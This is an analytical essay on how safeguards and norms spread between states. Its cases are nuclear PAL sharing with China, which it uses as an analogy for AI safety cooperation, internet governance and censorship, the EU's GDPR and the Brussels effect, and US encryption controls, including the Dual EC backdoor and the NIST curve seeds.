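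China asked for PALs a decade before Ding's Chinese case begins. In the early 1980s Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by then, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and he brought back a request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The department's reason looks weak, because the treaty bars helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, and it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state. The reason is stronger for Pakistan.

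By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China kept its nuclear weapons safe mainly through careful procedures rather than weapon design. When he visited the weapons laboratory in Mianyang that October, his hosts were particularly interested in working together on warhead safety. Hecker wanted to begin with basic research, which he considered the best way to build trust, and move on to warheads later. He agrees with Ding on this point.

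But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. As the programme grew to include civilian institutes, Los Alamos lost its close ties to the Chinese weapons scientists.

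The programme ended in 1999, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secrets through espionage but had probably used them to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also noted that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. Few people in Congress listened, and China broke off contact with the laboratories.

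When both governments wanted to resume a few years later, the Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and they never sent the letter. The scientists on both sides were willing to resume, but their governments disagreed over what they could admit about the earlier work.

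Hecker blames Washington, as might be expected of an advocate of cooperation writing decades later, but his own evidence shows that Washington had reason to be cautious. On 7 October 1994, the week he visited Mianyang, China tested a nuclear device as part of its work on a new generation of warheads, and his hosts didn't tell him. American engineers could hardly have helped make those warheads safer without learning about the new designs, and perhaps improving them.

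Still, his account weakens the view that China lacked only a history of contact. Chinese nuclear scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and leading weapons designers came in 1988. Hecker first visited Russia's weapons institutes in 1992, only two years before the agreement on warhead safety. Politics explains the difference better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American politicians feared unguarded Russian weapons and were prepared to pay for cooperation. Russia also had less to gain from American secrets, since the Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45.

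The two explanations are connected. A complex safeguard takes years of contact to pass on, and a spy scandal or a new Congress can end that contact at any time. A simple one can be explained in a single speech. Complexity therefore makes sharing politically harder, and politics determines whether engineers get the time to build trust. In China's case, the political obstacles seem to have come first.

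### What four cases can show

Ding chose his comparisons well. Neither American and Soviet engineers in 1961 nor American and Chinese engineers in 1990 had much reason to trust each other, so comparing those two cases shows how the complexity of the methods matters. Comparing China with Russia shows what difference trust makes when the methods are complex. But both pairs also differ in political climate, the recipient's experience with nuclear weapons and how worried Washington was, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of all these factors.

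Only one of the four cases involves a simple method, so the evidence on complexity depends heavily on what happened between 1961 and 1963. Accounts of American sharing with the Soviets disagree even about the decade. According to some, the first direct American approach came in 1971, and the Soviets weren't interested. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviets relied instead on "people watching people who watched still other people", although a former Soviet general implied that they had technical controls too. Officials clearly made the idea public in the early 1960s, but it is uncertain how much this changed Soviet practice, and the Soviet leadership had strong reasons of its own to control its weapons tightly.

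France would be a useful fifth case, although Ding was studying rivals and France is an ally. The law was an obstacle there too, but Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American officials got around legal limits on helping the French nuclear programme in the 1970s. French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This fits both explanations, since the French were easier to trust than a rival and politically easier to help.

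The four cases refute the idea that a safeguard will spread whenever both sides want it, because China is a clear counterexample. But they can't show how often such failures happen, or that a recipient goes without the safeguard when the leader withholds it. In 1994 Hecker's team guessed that China might already have had help with PALs from Russia, although the Russian sources he later examined hardly mention work on safety. In July 1996 China claimed to have tested a device with explosives that are much less likely to go off in an accident, a safety improvement it had wanted for years. Pakistan says it developed its own code locks. If these accounts are right, countries that could not get American help still got similar safeguards, though later and perhaps with less reliable results.

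### The analogy in AI policy

Writers on AI policy have used PALs as a precedent for helping a rival make its AI safer. The US National Security Commission on AI recommended in its 2021 final report that the government fund research on ways to keep unauthorised users from operating or reprogramming autonomous weapons. It suggested sharing the results with Russia and China "if appropriate", and cited the sharing of PALs, though it dated this to the 1970s. The commission doubted that AI had an equivalent, because an equivalent would have to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without making the weapon much more effective in combat.

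RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) develops this doubt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil the values of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as American ones. Developers can take a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks and use it to train the model to be better at them. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs. RAND also recalls the worry that if Pakistan had better control over its nuclear weapons, it might keep them closer to launch, increasing the overall risk.

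Many AI safety methods also improve the product, which weakens the analogy with PALs. Countries don't acquire nuclear weapons for their locks, but customers do want a chatbot that follows instructions, so Chinese companies adopted training from human feedback without any help from the American government. The method spread easily because it carries no particular values, so its spread is little evidence of whether American values went with it.

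The analogy works better for safeguards that bring a developer no commercial benefit, such as protection against the theft of a model or a way to check that a military system can't act without orders. Rival governments might both want these safeguards and still fail to share them. Their engineers would have to examine each other's most secret systems, and each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the code.

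RAND recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous, partly because contact now could make technical cooperation easier later. It argues that a lack of earlier contact held back cooperation with China and Pakistan on PALs. That is plausible for Pakistan, but Hecker describes considerable contact with China. The State Department also started with the safest subjects in China, and Hecker hoped that success with them would lead back to warhead safety. The cooperation improved security at China's civilian nuclear sites, and the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but it never led back to warhead safety. American and Chinese experts met at the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026, but by then strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security too,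 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to organise the meeting (NTI, 2026).

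## American internet design, national firewalls and European privacy law

The internet's designers published their specifications for anyone to copy, avoiding the secrecy that made nuclear safeguards so hard to share. The leader in this case is the United States, whose Defense Department paid for the early research and whose companies have led most internet businesses since. Nearly every country now uses the American design, but far fewer have adopted the political values that Americans associate with it. On privacy, many countries have followed the European Union, which leads in few internet products.

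### The values in the design

*Architectural Principles of the Internet* (Carpenter, 1996) set out the internet's design principles as leading engineers then understood them. Any network can join, whatever its hardware, as long as it uses the Internet Protocol, a common format for addressing and sending small packets of data. The network only has to pass the packets along, and the computers at either end do everything else because only they can do it reliably. For example, every network loses some packets, so the receiving computer has to check that a file has arrived whole. This "end-to-end" design also lets someone who invents a new service, such as the web, launch it without a phone company's permission.

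Private bodies handle the coordination the internet needs. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone can join, write technical standards by "rough consensus" and want to see several working versions of a standard before they adopt it. ICANN, a California non-profit, has coordinated domain names since 1998. Governments advise it, but its board can reject their advice.

Drexel writes that American engineers deliberately built the internet on libertarian principles, but is probably attributing later politics to the original design. David Clark, one of the internet's main architects, listed the original goals in a 1988 paper, *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, and free expression was not among them. The first goal was to connect existing networks, and the next was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed. Tracking who used what came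 last, which Clark attributed to the project's military setting.

The American government didn't consistently back the design either. In 1990 it began requiring federal agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, a rival set of standards that European governments also favoured. The Internet Protocol won anyway, because it already worked, its specifications were free and more and more people were using it.

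### How a country filters an open network

In 1993 the activist John Gilmore said that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it. That works only if there is another route. A government can filter foreign traffic in four steps:

1. It licenses the companies that carry traffic across the border and keeps the number of crossing points small.
2. It has those companies install equipment that reads passing packets. Each packet carries its destination address in readable form, since routers could not deliver it otherwise. When a user types in a website's name, the computer usually looks up the address with a readable request too.
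3. The equipment compares the address or name with a list of banned ones.
4. If it finds a match, it drops the packet, returns a false address or sends both computers a forged message that ends the connection.

A censor can do all this and stay connected to the rest of the internet. The design allows for lost packets, and a user's computer often can't tell a censored packet from a lost one. The principles also left confidentiality to users. Carpenter called it "highly desirable" for carriers to protect the privacy of traffic, but the design doesn't require it. Encryption now hides the content of most web pages, though it often leaves the name of the site visible. The end-to-end design also helps users evade a filter, because they can send encrypted traffic through a computer abroad until the censor finds that computer and blocks it.

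China's "Great Firewall" is the best-known example. In the blog post *Internet Censorship Around the World*, the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes traced connections from St. Louis to the Chinese search engine Baidu and found that they converged on a China Telecom gateway. The company attributed a delay of about 152 milliseconds just before the gateway to filtering, although crossing the Pacific could account for much of it. The Chinese government leaves most of the filtering to internet providers. Governments can also intervene elsewhere. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, by Hall, Aaron and colleagues, describes government methods ranging from interception at exchange points to software on users' own devices.

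Drexel thinks the outcome might have been different if Washington had used its influence over the early Chinese internet instead of issuing statements about digital rights. Tighter limits on American companies, some of which sold China filtering equipment, might have delayed the firewall. But the four steps mainly require control over a country's own carriers, which the Chinese government always had.

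### The contest over who governs

In January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, made internet freedom an official aim of American foreign policy. By early 2011 her department had awarded more than $20 million in grants, partly for tools that evade filters. American diplomats also defended "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups take part in decisions alongside governments. Russia and China wanted governments to decide, preferably through the United Nations. Sherman and Morgus, in *Authoritarians Are Exporting Surveillance Tech*, use the term "digital deciders" for a third group of countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, that had not settled on either model.

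The dispute came to a head in Dubai in December 2012, when the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Pepper and Sharp, two employees of the American network equipment maker Cisco, wrote a detailed account of the meeting. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments the right to manage the internet's names and addresses. Other proposals would have recognised a right to regulate the "national segment" of the internet. The United States and its allies kept all mention of the internet out of the treaty, but some of the language reappeared in a non-binding resolution.

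In *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*, Ermert (2012) reported from the hall on how that resolution passed. Late at night the chairman asked for a "sense of the room", delegates held up their name plates, and he declared the resolution adopted. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected.

The only official vote came the following night, on a right of access for states to international telecommunication services. Sudan and Cuba, both under sanctions, had originally wanted a right of access to websites. Iran called for the vote, the text passed, and the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty. 89 countries signed and 55 did not. The 55 included Japan and most of Europe, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. In the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, the agency's secretary-general pointed out that the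 signatories represented most of the world's people.

The American side was clearly in the minority at 89 to 55, but nobody knows how many of the 89 wanted governments to take over running the internet. Lawrence Strickling, the American official responsible for internet policy, told senators that 89 countries had "joined in a resolution" to expand the ITU's authority over it, but the treaty they signed also dealt with matters such as mobile roaming charges and electronic waste. Pepper and Sharp think the access vote did more than any other disagreement to split the conference, so some of the 55 might have signed without that vote.

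Losing in Dubai did the United States little harm, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it. ICANN and the engineers carried on as before. The United States only had to prevent the wide agreement that supporters of government control needed to replace the existing arrangements.

### The end of American oversight

American surveillance soon damaged the American position more than the conference had. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting foreigners' internet communications on a huge scale, partly through American companies. That October the heads of ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force and other technical bodies called for a faster move away from American oversight. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its role in the naming system.

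*Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016) presented the end of the US government's contract with ICANN as the last step of a privatisation that President Clinton had begun in 1997. The plan did date from then, but Snowden's revelations help explain the timing. Strickling called the American role "largely clerical", with officials confirming that ICANN had followed its procedures before it changed the master list of top-level domains such as .com. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, the contract arguably gave Washington more influence over ICANN than any other government had. Other governments cited the contract as a reason for the UN to take over.

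Among other conditions, the United States ruled out any plan that would hand its role to a government or group of governments. ICANN's community spent two years working out a plan that gave companies, engineers and other participants the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its board. A federal court in Texas refused to block the handover, and the American contract expired on 1 October 2016, as Strickling announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*.

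Strickling told the Senate that almost 30 of the 89 Dubai signatories had by then backed the plan in ICANN's committee of governments. He had reason to emphasize this support, since he was defending the plan before a subcommittee whose chairman opposed it, and a country could back the plan simply to end the American role. Still, it suggests that giving up a privilege won support for the rest of the American model. ICANN has since acted independently of Washington's allies in at least one hard case. At the end of February 2022, Ukraine asked it to shut off Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused within days, saying it had to stay neutral.

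On 17 December 2025 the UN finished a review of internet policy twenty years after its World Summit on the Information Society. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* states that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It also makes permanent the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting that makes no binding decisions. Member states adopted the text without a vote, although they had rejected a compromise draft only days before the deadline, according to Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain.

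Governments agreed on these words partly because they could interpret them differently. The resolution also calls for the forum to work on a dialogue among governments. In the meeting transcript, Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), India supports the multi-stakeholder approach but emphasises the "primary role of states" in global decisions. RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, summarised the outcome as favouring a "multilateral approach", which usually means decisions by governments.

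Although the resolution endorsed the form of governance that the United States had defended for decades, the United States distanced itself from parts of the text. It didn't call for a vote, but it objected to anything that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", and to references to disinformation and hate speech, which it saw as threats to free expression. It also rejected the passages on gender and climate change.

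### Which American preferences lasted

The common protocol has lasted because a country that abandons it loses easy contact with everyone else. Even China uses it, since Chinese companies need to trade abroad. Private management of names and standards has lasted for a similar reason, because two competing lists of domain names could send the same web address to different places, and nobody has offered a replacement that most countries would accept. It also helped that the system already worked when governments began to fight over it.

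Free expression had no such protection, because a country can filter political speech and still buy and sell online. When Strickling testified, the American organisation Freedom House had recorded five consecutive years of decline in internet freedom worldwide. By 2025 it had recorded fifteen. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The 2025 resolution calls on states to refrain from shutdowns, but governments still order them, often citing public order or cheating in exams. These governments seem to feel they owe an explanation, so there may be a weak norm against shutdowns.

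### Privacy and the Brussels effect

The main European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people the right to see their data and, in many cases, have it deleted. It also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

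The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. She argues that one jurisdiction's rules can spread through markets when five conditions hold:

| Condition | Why it matters | In the case of the GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market size | Companies would rather comply than leave. | The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers. |
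| Regulatory capacity | Officials need the expertise and powers to enforce the rules. | Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. |
| Strict rules | A company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too. | Few countries had rules as strict in 2018. |
| Immobile targets | Companies can't escape by moving. | The law follows users in Europe, wherever the company is based. |
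| Indivisible products | One version for the whole world costs less than several. | This varies from company to company. |

This list does not include capability. Bradford distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies apply European rules worldwide, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to face the same costs.

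The last condition is the weakest for privacy. In May 2018 Microsoft said it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere. But Facebook had just changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them outside the GDPR. Several American newspapers blocked European readers. A company can usually guess where a user is, so it can offer Europeans more privacy than everyone else if it thinks the difference is worth the trouble.

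### Copied laws and changed practice

The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 120 countries with data privacy laws in early 2017 and 172 in early 2025. Many of these laws resemble the European ones, but the total overstates European influence because some countries would have legislated anyway. Sweden passed a national data law in 1973, before any Europe-wide law existed. The same year, an advisory committee to the US government drew up a code of fair information practices, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted similar principles in 1980. Congress applied such principles mainly to federal agencies and never passed a general privacy law for companies, but the EU later turned the principles Americans had helped to write into strict law.

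European influence is easier to see where countries changed specific rules to satisfy the EU, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate. Japan adopted extra rules before it won EU approval in 2019, but they cover only data from Europe, so Japanese citizens gained little from them. South Korea made its privacy regulator more independent in 2020 and won approval the next year.

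Evidence on what companies do is mixed. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The sites, including those the GDPR did not cover, cut back on connections to outside companies such as advertisers and analytics services. That is good evidence of a *de facto* Brussels effect, at least in the short run. But in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that a 15% drop in websites' use of such companies had disappeared by the end of 2018.

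Compliance can also be superficial. Cookie banners spread around the world much faster than real choice about tracking did. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common tools for collecting consent. Only about 12% met minimum requirements that the researchers drew from European law, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept.

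Enforcement is often even weaker in countries that copied the law. Brazil passed its version in 2018, but its regulator didn't impose a fine until July 2023, when it fined a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais (about $3,000). South Africa passed a law in 2013, but most of its duties became enforceable only in 2021. Such delays are common when a government has to build a regulator from nothing, and they don't prove that a law will fail. But because of them, the number of laws passed is a poor measure of how companies treat people's data.

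China changed the European model the most. Its 2021 personal information law borrows many European concepts and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover. It restrains companies but leaves police and security agencies with wide surveillance powers. China adopted Europe's consumer protection without the fundamental right underlying it, which also limits the state. Acharya's idea of localisation fits this case well.

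### The EU reconsiders

The EU has begun to loosen the rules that others copied. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One part would have narrowed the definition of personal data in the GDPR. Data might not have counted as personal for a company that couldn't identify the person behind it, even if someone else could. Other changes would make it easier to train AI on personal data and reduce the number of cookie banners.

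The privacy campaigner Max Schrems, quoted in the IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, called the Commission's proposal "a gift to U.S. Big Tech". A technology industry association wanted the Commission to go further. Stieffatre, in *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*, reports that the governments of Slovenia, Estonia and Austria saw no need to amend the GDPR, while Germany's favoured doing so.

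The member states agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they rejected the narrower definition of personal data, as European privacy regulators had urged, but accepted wider use of sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification, with added safeguards. Websites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure audiences or keep a device secure, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) thinks the position often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

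None of this is law yet. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, and noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, has analysed more than 1,000 of the Parliament's amendments on privacy alone (noyb's *Ranking*). In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). The package's separate AI part moved faster, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on it in May (Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026)).

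Officials promoting the package say it will cut costs and make Europe more competitive. Bradford's theory requires lasting political support for strict rules within a jurisdiction, which is harder to maintain when its politicians blame those rules for its lag in technology. If the changes pass, companies that apply European standards worldwide could relax them everywhere at once. Countries that copied the European laws would keep their own versions until their parliaments changed them.

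## American controls on encryption and what replaced them

National firewalls are easier to run when internet traffic is readable, and in the early 1990s nearly all of it was. Encryption was starting to change that, and the United States led the world in it. The National Security Agency (NSA) made and broke codes for the American government, and American companies sold much of the world's software. The government wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad and to be able to read what people encrypted at home. By 2000 it had lifted most of its restrictions. The leader in this dispute is a state, unlike in later disputes over messages and backups, where it is a firm.

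### Keys and key length

Encryption combines a message with a secret number, called a key, to produce text that nobody can read without the right key. If the method is sound, an attacker can only try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit of length doubles their number. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the length of the key makes an enormous difference:

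| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this, public key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will decrypt it.

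With end-to-end encryption, the keys stay on the devices of the people communicating, so the company that carries the messages can't read them, even if a court orders it to.

### Export limits and the Clipper chip

American law treated encryption as a munition until 1996, and for most of that time companies could readily export only products with keys of about 40 bits. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that companies often sold the weak version at home too, because making two versions was expensive. The export limit therefore often applied in effect to Americans, although Congress had never limited encryption inside the country.

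In April 1993 the White House proposed a different approach for telephones. The government would give the public a strong cipher in a microchip, called Clipper, and keep a copy of each chip's key. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The Treasury held one half of the copy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the other.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key for it.
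3. The chip also transmitted a short block of data that contained the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key.
4. Police with legal authority to listen would obtain both halves of the permanent key, use them to recover the temporary key, and decrypt the call.

Companies didn't have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper phones that the rest of the market would follow. The plan went badly, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received on the proposal were favourable. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed it. Many critics didn't trust the government with the keys, and the NSA kept the cipher secret.

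Then Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could send random blocks until one passed, on average after about 65,000 tries. The call would still be encrypted, but the police would get a useless key. Blaze's method took about 40 minutes, too long for most phone calls, though Kehl and colleagues call his discovery the final death blow. The discovery probably did more damage to the government's claim that people could trust a design they weren't allowed to examine. When the NSA published the cipher in 1998, researchers found no practical way to break it.

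Officials kept trying to get copies of keys by other means. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems for recovering keys. Licences would last six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on these systems, and more than forty others later joined.

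### Why the controls gave way

By then anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it outside the United States. In 1993 an American software association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. The association stood to gain from a high foreign count, but in 1998 a presidential advisory committee also concluded that export controls had helped foreign competitors, including German, Swiss and Israeli companies.

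People could also get the code for free. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years, then prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program legally.

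Courts disagreed about the controls. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. In another case, officials let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and a judge in Washington dismissed his complaint. An appeals panel sided with Bernstein in May 1999. Four months later the White House announced that it would lift nearly all limits on retail encryption products.

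Jarvis and Martin interviewed participants to find out which of these pressures ended the key-copying policy. They conclude that the decisive one was the technology industry's argument that foreigners wouldn't buy products to which Washington had the keys. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer in the early 1990s, told them that nobody had looked at this argument very closely. Foreign governments might have accepted the scheme if they had held the keys for products sold in their own countries. Another former NSA official thought the court rulings had been the main cause. Only about a dozen people agreed to an interview, more than twenty years after the events, so this is weak evidence for ranking the causes. But the industry's argument depended on foreign supply, because American companies would have had much less to lose if customers abroad had had no other suppliers.

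The United States didn't win broad support abroad either. France supported the American proposal, as did Britain until its government changed in 1997, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on grounds of civil liberties. The OECD declined to endorse the proposal in 1997, and the European Commission warned that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

American diplomats had one success in December 1998, when they persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to restrict mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. Nine months later the United States abandoned its own limits, leaving the governments that had gone along with it to defend a policy it no longer held. The group soon dropped the restriction too.

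Programmers had built the American limit on key length into their software, and the weak ciphers remained there after the policy ended. In 2015, fifteen years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys of the 1990s and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. The NSA's public website was among those affected.

### An open competition and a hidden weakness

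Since 1977 the American standard cipher had been the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed with help from the NSA. It had a 56-bit key, and the NSA had asked for changes to its internal tables without saying why. Many people suspected that the changes hid a deliberate weakness. In the early 1990s it turned out that the tables protected DES against a form of attack that researchers outside IBM and the government hadn't discovered when IBM designed the cipher.

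NIST chose the replacement for DES very differently. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new cipher. They had to publish their designs, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted fifteen entries, and for two years the entrants and other researchers publicly tried to break them. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists from IBM and RSA, two leading American companies. Cryptographers polled at a conference that spring had also ranked Rijndael first.

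The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA approved it for American secrets in 2003, and it is now the most widely used cipher of its type, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find a better attack on a shortened version of AES, but the attack doesn't affect systems in use. NIST's competitions are meant to expose candidates to public attack, and the researchers also significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate in a later one, before anyone had to rely on it.

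The American government had great influence over AES because it wrote the rules and picked the winner. But it couldn't use that influence to add a weakness or favour an American product without many experts noticing. Other countries accepted its authority partly for that reason, and partly because the cipher was free, fast and good.

NIST was much less open about Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published in 2006. Computers make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a special rule. It is easy to add a point to itself a known number of times, but practically impossible to work out that number from the result.

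The standard fixed two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator kept a secret number s, used the point sQ to produce its output, and used sP to produce its next secret number. This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and set P = dQ. They could then recover sQ from the output, with some guessing to fill in the 16 bits the generator left out, and multiply it by d to get sP, since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. That would give them the next secret number and let them predict all later output.

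Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. The NSA hadn't explained how it chose the points, but several companies shipped the generator anyway. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days and withdrew it the next year. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. Nobody has published d, so there is no mathematical proof of the backdoor. But the other evidence is strong enough that Cook (2026) states it as a fact in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

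The weakness didn't stay under one government's control. By 2012 an intruder had changed the code of firewalls made by Juniper, an American company that used Dual EC, to substitute a different point Q. Whoever chose it could probably decrypt traffic that passed through the firewalls.

Distrust also hurt other NSA designs. Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted when the agency offered two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2018, ISO dropped them from its plans for a lightweight encryption standard, although nobody had found a backdoor in either. This is fairly direct evidence that a leader can lose influence over standards without losing technical ability.

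### The unexplained seeds

Dual EC also revived doubts about the elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000. The NSA had supplied those as well, and one of them, P-256, now protects much of the web. To generate each curve, the agency put an arbitrary number, the seed, through a scrambling function that nobody can reverse. The output determined the curve's shape.

This was meant to show that nobody had chosen a curve because it had a secret weakness. But an agency that knew of a rare weakness could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, and the NSA never said where its seeds came from. In 2005 a German-led group called Brainpool published alternative curves with seeds taken from the digits of π and e, so that nobody could have picked the seeds to produce a weak curve.

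Some suspicion of the NSA was self-interested. Koblitz and Menezes recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of RSA's patented method alleged a backdoor in a competing NSA signature standard. Koblitz and Menezes also thought it implausible that the NSA knew of a weakness in the curves that everyone else had missed. The most popular story about the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words.

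Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) settled the question of the seeds' origin in October. The company's model, Claude, found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256 came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

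The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible because it leaves few seeds the NSA could have chosen from. The two years in which the NSA made the curves contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Valsorda allows for 16 usable curves from each second, a generous margin to cover some rejected seeds that nobody can yet explain. That gives about 2³⁰ curves in total, or a billion. In 2017 Tanja Lange and Bernstein, the former plaintiff, described a way to plant a weak curve, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, a trillion times as many. If a weakness affected as many as one curve in a billion, researchers would probably have found it in 25 years of work.

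Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the NIST curves, and websites kept using them through the years of suspicion. But OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, switched its default to Bernstein's rival curve, Curve25519, in 2014. Valsorda offered a bounty for the seeds partly because speculation was undermining confidence in sound cryptography, and he now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519. The NSA could have prevented most of this by publishing a few lines of code in 2000.

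### Encryption by default

Almost nobody used PGP, because it was too hard to use. People got end-to-end encryption when companies turned it on for them. Signal, a messaging app from a tiny American group called Open Whisper Systems, had the best-regarded design. Its protocol changes keys constantly, so a thief who steals one key can't read the whole conversation. The group published its code and helped WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, add the protocol to its app. By April 2016, more than a billion people had end-to-end encryption, most of them because it was on by default.

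WhatsApp's use of Signal's protocol is a much better example of built-in design than anything the American government attempted. WhatsApp's founders already cared about privacy, Apple had encrypted iMessage end to end since 2011, and Snowden's revelations had made customers more interested in privacy. WhatsApp might therefore have encrypted its messages without Signal, but probably later and less well. WhatsApp also got the protocol for free and didn't need to read messages to make money.

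WhatsApp adopted only some of Signal's values. Signal keeps almost no information about its users, while WhatsApp keeps records such as who contacts whom, and for years it left message backups without end-to-end encryption. An encryption protocol can protect the content of messages, but it doesn't stop a company from collecting other data about its users.

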